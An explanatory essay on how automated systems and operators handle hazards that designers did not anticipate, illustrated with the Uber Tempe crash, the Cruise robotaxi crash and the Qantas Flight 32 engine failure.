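# Human-machine teaming in unanticipated situations: how a system can report risks its designers did not foresee

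## Hazards outside a system's categories, and what a report requires

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems each do part of a shared task. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, a control-room crew and a plant computer, and a rescue team and its drones. The people rely on the machine to warn them of danger, and its warnings cover the dangers that somebody thought to list.

An alarm in a basement boiler room might monitor water temperature, steam pressure and smoke, and ring a bell upstairs if any of them passes its limit. If a bird's nest blocks the flue while the gas burner is running, exhaust spills back into the room and carbon monoxide builds up around a caretaker working there. The alarm is working as designed, but temperature, pressure and smoke all stay within their limits, so the panel shows three green lights and the bell doesn't ring.

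An alert, such as the ringing of the alarm's bell, is a message that a system sends when a predefined condition comes true. Categories are the classes of object, fault or event that the designers built the system to recognise and act on. All the categories, with the relations between them, form the system's ontology, which Cardier (2024), in *Communicating Unnamable Risks*, likens to a dictionary from which the machine operates. The operator is the person who supervises the system or works with it and has to step in when it fails. An unanticipated hazard, such as carbon monoxide for this alarm, is a source of harm that the system's designers did not provide for, whether or not anyone else could have foreseen it.

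### Three kinds of unanticipated hazard

A heating engineer could have told those designers about blocked flues. Whether an event is a surprise depends on what a person knows. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls an extreme event a black swan if it surprises people given their knowledge and beliefs. He separates events that nobody knows of, events that are unknown to the people assessing the risk but known to others, and events that people have considered and judged too improbable to happen. A slightly different division, based on where the missing knowledge lies, is more useful for a machine's warnings.

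Designers fail to foresee some hazards that other people know well. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report to which Aven contributed, describes an example from an offshore platform. Workers noticed moisture on the outside of a valve. It was produced water, the salty water that comes up with oil and gas, at about 120°C, and it was cracking the bolts that held the valve together. Risk assessors concluded that the valve could wait for a later maintenance shutdown, but the bolts broke before then. Specialists in the company knew this type of corrosion well, and it had already broken two of four bolts elsewhere on the same platform. The assessors had not heard of those cases, or did not know that whoever chose the bolts had assumed they would never touch produced water.

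Hazards that the designers considered and dismissed belong here too, because they are missing from an operator's console just as hazards nobody thought of are. Before fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, a consultancy had warned the company that ran it about a long-lasting high-pressure gas fire, but people at a later meeting judged the probability too small to act on.

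Other hazards are unforeseen combinations of familiar events. Any drilling company's risk analysis would obviously include a blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. On the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, the crew misjudged pressure tests and missed fluid entering the well, although it was visible in the logs. The system for diverting gas then failed to divert it, and the valve that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well did not seal it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association doubts that anyone foresaw this sequence, and notes that risk analysts who do spot such a combination usually dismiss it as too improbable.

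A few hazards are new to everyone. A new virus is the usual example, but there are also examples in engineering. Natural gas can explode in the open air, but until about 1960 the accepted view was that it could not. Experiments supported that view because they used too little gas. The association thinks such hazards are less likely in an industry with long experience and strong knowledge.

Different kinds of unanticipated hazard require different warnings. If somebody already knows the hazard, a rough description may be enough for the right person to name it. If the hazard is a combination, the machine may already have a category for each part and lack only the connection between them. If the hazard is new to everyone, nobody can name it, and the operator will have to reason from whatever the machine can show.

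### Why a longer list is not enough

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that no list of hazards will be long enough for an autonomous system such as a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot. People will invent new objects after the system is in service, and its owners may not install updates. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, trusting that someone nearby will help. A successful product ends up in countries and settings its developers never considered. The possible combinations of actors and conditions grow exponentially, so no testing tool can cover them all. Attackers also look for weaknesses that nobody prepared for.

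This is a position paper and does not measure how often such events happen or how much harm they do, so a developer cannot use it to decide how much to spend on them. Its argument that some will always remain is convincing. The point about combinations would probably be enough on its own to support that claim, since it holds even when every object is familiar and the designer was careful. Very little of the argument depends on things that are new to everyone. One of the paper's examples is agricultural machinery in a field, which is strange to the car even though the farmer uses it routinely.

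Hazard analysis before deployment can find many of the hazards that a system has no category for. In 2012, about 3,500 kilograms of hydrocarbons leaked during a test on a Norwegian installation because one valve on the way to the flare was shut while the others were open. Gas at 129 bar had reached pipe designed for 16 bar. The investigators concluded that a hazard and operability study, in which a team works out what would happen if each flow or pressure departed from the plan, could have found the weakness. Investigators also concluded that an assessment of the whole loading system would have exposed the faults behind a 2007 spill at the Statfjord A platform, where a broken loading hose let some 4,400 cubic metres of crude oil into the sea. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association admits that these conclusions have the benefit of hindsight, and that a better analysis does not always lead anyone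 to change the equipment. To help find hazards that other people already know about, its checklist has analysts consider whether they have sought expertise their team lacks and whether they have assessed what happens if their assumptions are false.

Marron and colleagues also suggest ways for developers to imagine more situations. Developers can picture the system in a harder setting than the intended one, such as a suburban car in a medieval alley full of tourists, and apply what they learn to the intended setting. They can also look for places where a simulation seems too uniform. If the simulated pedestrians all behave alike, developers should ask how the car would respond to a street juggler.

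For teams of people and machines, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a more systematic search. The analyst draws the human's and the machine's cycles of observing and deciding side by side, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. In their example, an imaginary aid for air traffic controllers, this analysis shows that the recommended landing order could keep changing or take too long to understand. The method takes few resources and can be used early in development, but Larwood and colleagues do not claim that it is exhaustive. They suggest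 that the machine could notify people when it nears the edge of its design conditions, but concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that checking where it lies is an open research question.

### Five steps from hazard to understanding

A warning during operation has to catch any hazard the analysts miss. The warning must pass five steps, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose the boiler's controller also measures the draught in the flue to adjust the burner's air supply.

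1. The machine senses the thing. Some instrument responds to the hazard or to one of its effects. The boiler has no carbon monoxide sensor, but the draught reading drops.
2. The machine represents it. The signal becomes something the software can work with. Here the low draught exists as a number for tuning the burner, and there is no category "blocked flue" for it to fall under.
3. The machine judges it hazardous. Some rule or calculation has to connect the reading with harm. The controller has none; it merely changes the air supply.
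4. The machine reports it, in time and to somebody who can act.
5. The operator understands. If the bell does ring, a caretaker who has only ever known it to mean overheating may go down to look at the boiler, into the gas.

The order helps locate a failure, which matters because repairing one step does not fix a failure at another. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her seconds before the impact, so a better sensor would not have saved her.

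Marron and colleagues formally define an object, event or state as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the class it belongs to, or if the system has one but cannot connect this instance with it at the time. They call the general condition, in which a system meets things that have no interpretation inside it, ontological deficit. An example of the second case is a machine that has "pedestrian" in its ontology but fails to apply it to the person in front of it.

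### What the operator brings

The fifth step has several parts. The standard account of them is situation awareness, which *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, takes from the researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An operator can hear a bell without knowing what it means, or know what it means but fail to foresee what will happen next.

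Comprehension draws on a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and what it will do next. This model is general and changes slowly, while a situation model covers what is happening now, such as the current state of this boiler room with this caretaker in it. Team members have a shared mental model when their knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other overlaps enough for each to predict what the others will need. Experiments have tested this idea with a "synthetic teammate", a software agent that fills one seat in a crew. Common ground, a term from the study of conversation, is what the parties can take for granted between them. The National Academies committee treats it as another name for shared situation awareness, and prefers the term "shared situation awareness" because researchers have better measures for it.

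The committee expects frequent mismatches between people and AI systems because they take in the world through different sensors and probably interpret it through different models. This is the committee's judgement, and it gives no measured rate. It also insists that a team is aware of something only if the member who needs the information has it. In the case of the corroding bolts, the specialists who knew about the problem were not in the room.

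Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and overlook what it does not mention. A caretaker who glances at three green lights understandably looks no further, because the lights have been right every day for years.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this predicament. In Bainbridge's account, designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove him from the system. They automate what they can and leave him "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The central irony is that the person they distrusted now has the hardest cases, and they have given little thought to helping him with them.

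He is also less able to handle them than before, partly because skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to act on very little information. Automatic control can also hide a problem by correcting for a drift until the drift is too large to correct. In the boiler room, a controller that keeps adjusting the air supply does something similar.

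Operators also cannot keep a continuous watch for hazards the alarms do not cover. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms must do the monitoring. This is sensible advice for hazards the designers listed, but it does not help with unanticipated ones, because the alarms detect only what is on the list.

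Training helps up to a point. She notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers have to teach general strategies, and that written procedures will never cover every possibility. She finds it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on their intelligence. In a short paper, she argues mostly from process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and reports no measurements of her own. She establishes a difficulty in the division of labour, but finding out how large it is in a given cockpit or control room takes experiments.

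### The argument that such a report is impossible

If the operator cannot find the hazard unaided, the machine will have to help, and there is a simple argument that it cannot. Cardier puts the conclusion without qualification: at present no artificial intelligence can communicate a condition that it lacks the words to describe. (For support she cites a work from 2015, which is old for a claim about the present state of AI.) Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

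1. A machine composes every report from its ontology.
2. Designers fix the ontology before the machine goes to work.
3. An unanticipated hazard is not in the ontology.
4. Therefore the machine cannot report an unanticipated hazard.

The claim that every report comes from the system's ontology is true of alerts, which convey little more than a category, but much less true of gauges and live camera pictures. These pass on a measurement or an image and leave the viewer to classify it. Designers still choose what to measure, but a measurement can reflect a much wider range of causes than a list of faults covers. A draught gauge, for example, responds to a nest, a snowdrift or a damper that somebody forgot to open.

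Designers largely fix a conventional system's categories before it encounters a new hazard. Engineers can update the software, and it can learn, but usually only after the first encounter, when people may already have been hurt. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in free text, are less constrained because their descriptions are not limited to a short list of labels. Such a model may still fail to notice a hazard or to mention it.

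A system with no category for a hazard may still be able to make true and useful statements about it. Its ontology may contain the hazard's parts, and often will when the hazard is a combination of familiar things. The system may also be able to describe the hazard by its properties. Marron and colleagues borrow from database research the idea of recording an object's properties without first deciding what class it belongs to. In their example, a system has no category for snakes, but it can store an object with a location and the property of crawling, and it has a rule that any living thing with big eyes, big teeth or the ability to crawl counts as dangerous. It can therefore record the snake and flag it as dangerous, whereas a system that accepts only members of known classes would misclassify the snake or leave it out. The rule is crude, since it would also flag a crawling baby, and the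 example is an untested sketch, but it shows that a missing category does not necessarily prevent a system from reporting a hazard.

There are at least four ways round the argument, then, and the boiler room has room for all of them.

The machine can report that a reading is unusual without knowing what is wrong, as in "The draught reading is unlike any in the past two winters." Out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods that test whether an input differs from the data a model was trained on, works on this principle. Its weakness is in judging which odd readings matter. Most are harmless, but each harmless one that reaches the operator is a false alarm, and an operator who gets enough false alarms will stop looking at them.

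A system can show the underlying state. A display of fuel going in, air going in and exhaust coming out would let a caretaker see that the amounts no longer balance, whatever the cause. The caretaker, rather than the system, then has to classify and judge the problem, which takes the kind of knowledge and attention that Bainbridge expects automation to weaken.

A system can report a hazard it has no category for by reporting that an assumption has failed. The burner's program was written on the assumption that exhaust leaves through the flue, and a check on that condition would catch blockages from both nests and snow. On the Norwegian platform, an alert for produced water on the valve bolts would have worked even if nobody on shift knew about corrosion. Designers still have to list the assumptions in advance, but one assumption can cover a great many hazards.

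The machine can instead describe the hazard in words it already has: "Exhaust flow has halved. Fuel flow is unchanged. A person is in the room." It has no term for the danger these facts add up to, so the operator draws the conclusion. Although Cardier makes a firm claim about present machines, she proposes a dialogue of this sort, in which the operator's questions steer the machine towards the details that matter. This takes time and requires an operator who knows what to ask.

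None of the four helps if the first step fails, because each starts from a reading. If the boiler had no draught gauge or other instrument that the blocked flue affected, the machine would have nothing to report.

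## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

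The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the NTSB's final report, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail. The records include what the sensors detected, how the software labelled it, what the software predicted and where the operator was looking, which is enough to tell at which of the five steps the warning failed.

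### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg set out from the median on the car's left. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross two left-turn lanes, which were just beginning to form, and then the left through lane. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It relied on radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The NTSB timeline gives the label and the predicted path at each change:

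| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when a label lasted |
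| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, so sensing worked. The problems began with classification, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. It then classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

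The software now classed the situation as an emergency and, as programmed, delayed braking for one second. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

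### Three design rules that hid her path

The sensors kept measuring Herzberg's position as she moved towards the car's lane, but three rules prevented the software from using those positions to predict that she would cross it.

The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and its previous locations. Under one rule, whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored the earlier locations. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that a relabelled object would stay where it was.

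Another rule applied to objects labelled "other". The software gave vehicles and bicycles a goal, such as travelling along their lane, but gave "other" objects none because it had no information about what they would do. It treated an "other" object's current location as fixed and ignored the object unless that location was directly in the car's path. This was a poor assumption, because a sensor can measure how fast an object is moving even if nobody knows what it is.

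The design also did not consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. Accounts of this rule differ. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reported that the software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB final report, it could identify pedestrians elsewhere, and might even predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously. It did not assign them crossing as a goal. (In one passage the NTSB does blame the missing pedestrian label on the missing crosswalk, which may be where the confusion started.)

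Together, the rules made a correct prediction very unlikely. Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a pedestrian's path from movement alone, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the goal attached to that label led the software to predict that she would travel up the left lane. When the label changed, the software lost that history. In Marron and colleagues' terms, the software had a category for her but could not connect her with it.

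### Finding the collision path without a label

The NTSB's measurements are enough to work out what the system could have inferred from her positions alone. The northbound road is 51 feet wide at the crash site. It has two through lanes, each 13.6 feet wide, and a 4-foot bicycle lane on the far right, which leaves 19.8 feet next to the median for the turn lanes. Measured from the median kerb, the left through lane runs from 19.8 to 33.4 feet, and the car's lane from 33.4 to 47 feet.

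The NTSB final report places Herzberg about 10 feet from the kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, so she was about 19.8 feet from the kerb. The car was then 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second. If both kept going at the same speed:

- Her speed: (19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.8 feet per second, a brisk walk.
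- Time for the car to reach her line of travel: 243 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 3.7 seconds.
- Her distance from the kerb by then: 19.8 + (5.8 × 3.7) ≈ 41 feet.

That puts her well inside the car's lane when the car arrives. The calculation uses two positions and no label, and it shows the collision path almost four seconds before impact.

The two positions are approximate, but if each is wrong by up to a foot in either direction, she still ends up between about 36 and 46.5 feet from the kerb, in the car's lane. The calculation also has her entering that lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software recorded an object partly inside it.

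The car had enough room to stop, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car at this speed needs roughly 140 feet to stop, and this one had 243 feet.

Keeping the history would not have been enough, because the software also has to let measured movement override the goal that comes with a label. At 3.9 seconds the "vehicle" label had lasted for 0.3 seconds, so the software had a short history to work with, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane. A car also cannot brake every time a path projected from two positions crosses its own, because people often walk towards a road and stop at the kerb. That possibility was a weaker reason to doubt that she would keep crossing, since she was already in a traffic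 lane and still walking.

### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder or more suddenly than those limits allowed. When the software detected one, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

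Uber told the NTSB that it did not want false alarms from the experimental software to cause extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable, because the drivers behind were a real hazard. In the 18 months or so before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures do not show whether hard braking caused any of the 25.

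After the one-second suppression, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

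The pause was also supposed to give the operator time to act, but the software gave no alert when the pause began. (IEEE Spectrum reported that it did, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this.) An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late to prevent the crash, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. A quick response might still have reduced the speed of the impact.

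The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

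### What the operator could have known

Uber had mounted a tablet over the Volvo's central screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress. The operator could also tap it to record an interesting event outside, odd behaviour by the software or a problem with the equipment, so most of the reporting went from the operator to the company. Nothing in the NTSB's description of the tablet suggests that it could have shown the operator that the software had repeatedly changed its label for an object ahead over four seconds. During the last 19 minutes before the crash, the tablet showed nothing that required a response.

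The only warning was the sound 0.2 seconds before impact, which meant that the car was starting a controlled slowdown. It did not indicate that someone was in the road, or where. Even an operator with time to think would have had to look up and find the hazard herself.

The operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it, so the alert did not make her look up. She later told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

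The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Full braking would have prevented the collision if it had begun at least two seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the danger was already evident from her positions. If the software had then sounded a tone to indicate that something unidentified was crossing from the left, the operator would have had 1.9 seconds to look up, understand and start braking fully, which is tight but possible.

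Whether such a tone would be practical depends on how often the software reclassified harmless objects. If it did so at every other junction, a tone for each unstable label would soon have become a nuisance. Sounding it only when an object's measured movement led into the car's path would reduce the number of tones, but estimating by how much would require data from ordinary trips.

### Probable cause and Uber's changes

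The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that ran the tests, contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to the division's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

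The NTSB addressed the design rules in its separate findings, not in that statement. One finding is that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's known kinds of limitation, including the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The software failed to give a useful warning, and the company had made the operator its main protection against such a failure.

Uber had done little to make sure the operator could provide that protection. The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Until the autumn of 2017, every car carried a second employee who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then moved to one person per car so that it could run more cars, and argued that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors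 rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. The company knew that operators used their phones, because in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy and had dismissed nine.

When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two people in it again, along with a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past locations when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it would only soften an impact. Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on, and Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency.

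Uber ran the crash data through a version of the software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have prevented the crash. In Uber's simulation, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB repeated this result without questioning it. The new version also included other changes and labelled her correctly, so the result does not show whether keeping the history would have been enough when the label was wrong. Uber also said that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

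### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In a later crash, software classified a collision wrongly and then acted on the mistake. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on Exponent's published, partly redacted review and a law firm's report. The taxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it dropped the track two seconds before hitting her and labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently after that. The taxi began to brake for an unidentified obstacle, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her at that range, which contributed to a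 wrong estimate of her position, and the software recorded the frontal collision as a side impact.

Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its recall notice that after a collision the car would in many cases pull over and in others stay where it was, depending partly on where the impact had been. About a twentieth of a second after it stopped, the taxi started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software neither labelled nor tracked them. Remote staff connected only once the car was moving. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have gone as far as 100 feet. This check, which had nothing to do with pedestrians, limited the harm after the label had failed.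 Koopman argues that the software already had reason to stay put, because it had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her and had then lost track of her. In his view, it should have needed a person's approval before moving again.

### ISO 21448 and the Tempe pedestrian

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers hazards that can arise without such failures in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). It calls their causes functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification of what the vehicle should do is incomplete or a component does not perform well enough even though it is not broken.

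The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need no further change. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use. Unknown hazardous scenarios are difficult because nobody can design for them directly, so developers have to search for them through testing and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous matter less.

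The 2022 edition is still in force. ISO has approved work on a second edition, but the text was only a working draft in July 2026, so its contents may still change.

The standard came out four years after Herzberg's death, so Uber could not have followed it. If it had existed, the scenario's group would have depended on how narrowly it was described. "A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" was known and hazardous. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for it, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the engineers had not built this knowledge into the software, so the hazard was still unanticipated as far as the car's warnings were concerned.

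A much narrower description of the scenario is that the software relabels a person pushing a bicycle across the road so often that it never builds up a track. This problem combines familiar things, as the sequence on the Deepwater Horizon did, and Uber may well not have known about it before the crash. Developers would probably have found it without imagining it in that detail if they had taken the broad scenario seriously and tested the software with people who were carrying or pushing things.

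## Cockpit alerts on Qantas Flight 32 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Uber's test car gave its operator one sound, with no explanation, a fifth of a second before impact. Airline pilots have a much better warning system. It monitors the aircraft continuously, ranks the faults it detects and shows the crew a checklist for each one. It works less well when a single cause sets off many alerts at once, as happened on an Airbus A380 that landed safely in 2010 and on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

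### How cockpit alerts work

Airbus calls its cockpit alert system electronic centralised aircraft monitoring, or ECAM. Computers compare sensor readings with a list of fault conditions. When the readings meet one of these conditions, a central screen shows a message and the checklist for that fault, and a second screen may show a page about the affected system. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done.

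The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends that a message have three parts: the general system (such as HYD for hydraulics), the location within it, and the condition (such as FAIL, HOT or LOW). A typical A380 message is "FUEL FEED TK 2 MAIN+STBY PMPS FAULT", which means a fault in the main and standby pumps of a fuel tank. This format is meant to lead the crew to the correct checklist, but it has no place for a cause outside the faulty system.

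ECAM has three levels of alert. The most serious alerts are red, come with a sound and require immediate action. The next level is amber, comes with a different sound and requires the crew to be aware of the fault and then act. The least serious alerts are amber and silent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has a similar ranking, in which a warning needs an immediate response, a caution needs a later one, and an advisory may not need one (FAA, 2022).

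When several faults occur together, ECAM shows the checklist with the highest priority. Pilots must finish it before starting the next, but a more urgent fault interrupts whatever they are doing. ECAM also holds back many messages during busy parts of a flight, such as take-off.

### The engine failure on Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, at 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two bangs. According to *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, an incorrectly machined oil pipe had cracked inside engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The leaking oil caught fire, and the heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc sped up until it burst. Pieces went through the wing, a fuel tank and the underside of the fuselage, and debris damaged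 about 650 wires.

The first message was a warning that the turbine in engine 2 was overheating. The pilots followed its checklist, which was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat warning returned and the 30 seconds started again. While the pilots were shutting the engine down, they got another message that it had failed. They tried to discharge both of its fire extinguishers and got no confirmation that either had worked.

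By then many other messages were waiting. The pilots later recalled warnings about hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, landing gear, fuel, the aircraft's balance, and engines 1 and 4, among other things. Their list has 17 entries, several of which cover more than one message.

The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, which did not include this part of the flight. The ATSB therefore reconstructed the likely sequence from onboard data and the pilots' memories:

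| Minutes after the first message | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Turbine overheat message for engine 2 |
| Under 1 | Nearly all the warnings cleared, then came back 27 seconds later |
| 9 to 11 | Pilots opened the engine and hydraulic pages to check whether ECAM was working |
| 17 | Aircraft entered a holding pattern |
| 22 to 31 | Fuel page on screen for about eight minutes |
| 36 | Pilots finished the list of messages; status page appeared |
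| 44 | Pilots started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity |
| 73 | Pilots had completed all the required actions |
| 106 | Landing |

The pilots had told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes. According to the ATSB, all the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, which presumably includes reading the status page.

### The checklists the pilots questioned

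Nine minutes after the first message, the pilots saw that an alert about the Yellow hydraulic system was coming up. Engines 3 and 4, on the right wing, power that system, but all the damage they knew of was on the left. The pilots wondered whether the engine failure had damaged ECAM itself. After looking at the system pages and discussing them for some time, they decided that ECAM was probably working and followed the checklist.

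Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft. One piece of the disc had cut wires in the left wing and another had cut wires under the fuselage, which may be how the fault reached a system on the right. The pilots pictured damage to the left wing, so they doubted an accurate message that did not fit, and none of the other messages corrected that picture.

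The pilots also doubted the fuel checklists. They had begun to transfer fuel as part of the engine failure procedure, but when more fuel messages appeared, they decided not to transfer any more because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact. This was sensible, since debris had made holes in a tank in the left wing. Some fuel checklists reappeared after the pilots had finished them because one procedure reset the computer that managed the fuel.

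None of the messages showed that debris from one engine had damaged all these systems. The pilots learned more about the damage from other people. Passengers and cabin crew saw the damaged wing and leaking fuel almost immediately, but when the cabin crew called the cockpit, the pilots did not respond. Later, the second officer, a relief pilot, went into the cabin to look. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot showed him the tail camera's view, which was playing on the seat screens. From the lower deck he saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. Air traffic control also passed on reports that people on the Indonesian island of Batam had found aircraft parts.

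An engine throwing out pieces of a disc was a known hazard. The ATSB cites an industry study that counted 58 such failures between 1969 and 2006. Regulators required aircraft designers to limit the harm from these failures, for example by giving important systems separate backup wiring. The damage to the A380 exceeded what the official model predicted, but the aircraft could still fly. The airframe's designers had provided for this kind of event, but the cockpit alerts covered only the separate faults it caused.

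ECAM might have been able to report a connection between the faults without identifying their cause. An onboard computer recorded when the conditions for each warning were met, and many were met within the first half minute. A rule that detected such clusters could have produced a message like "Engine 2 has failed. Faults in several other systems began at the same time. Suspect a common cause." The rule would need testing, because the loss of one electrical supply can also produce several faults at once. But the message would have given the pilots a reason to expect faults in unlikely places.

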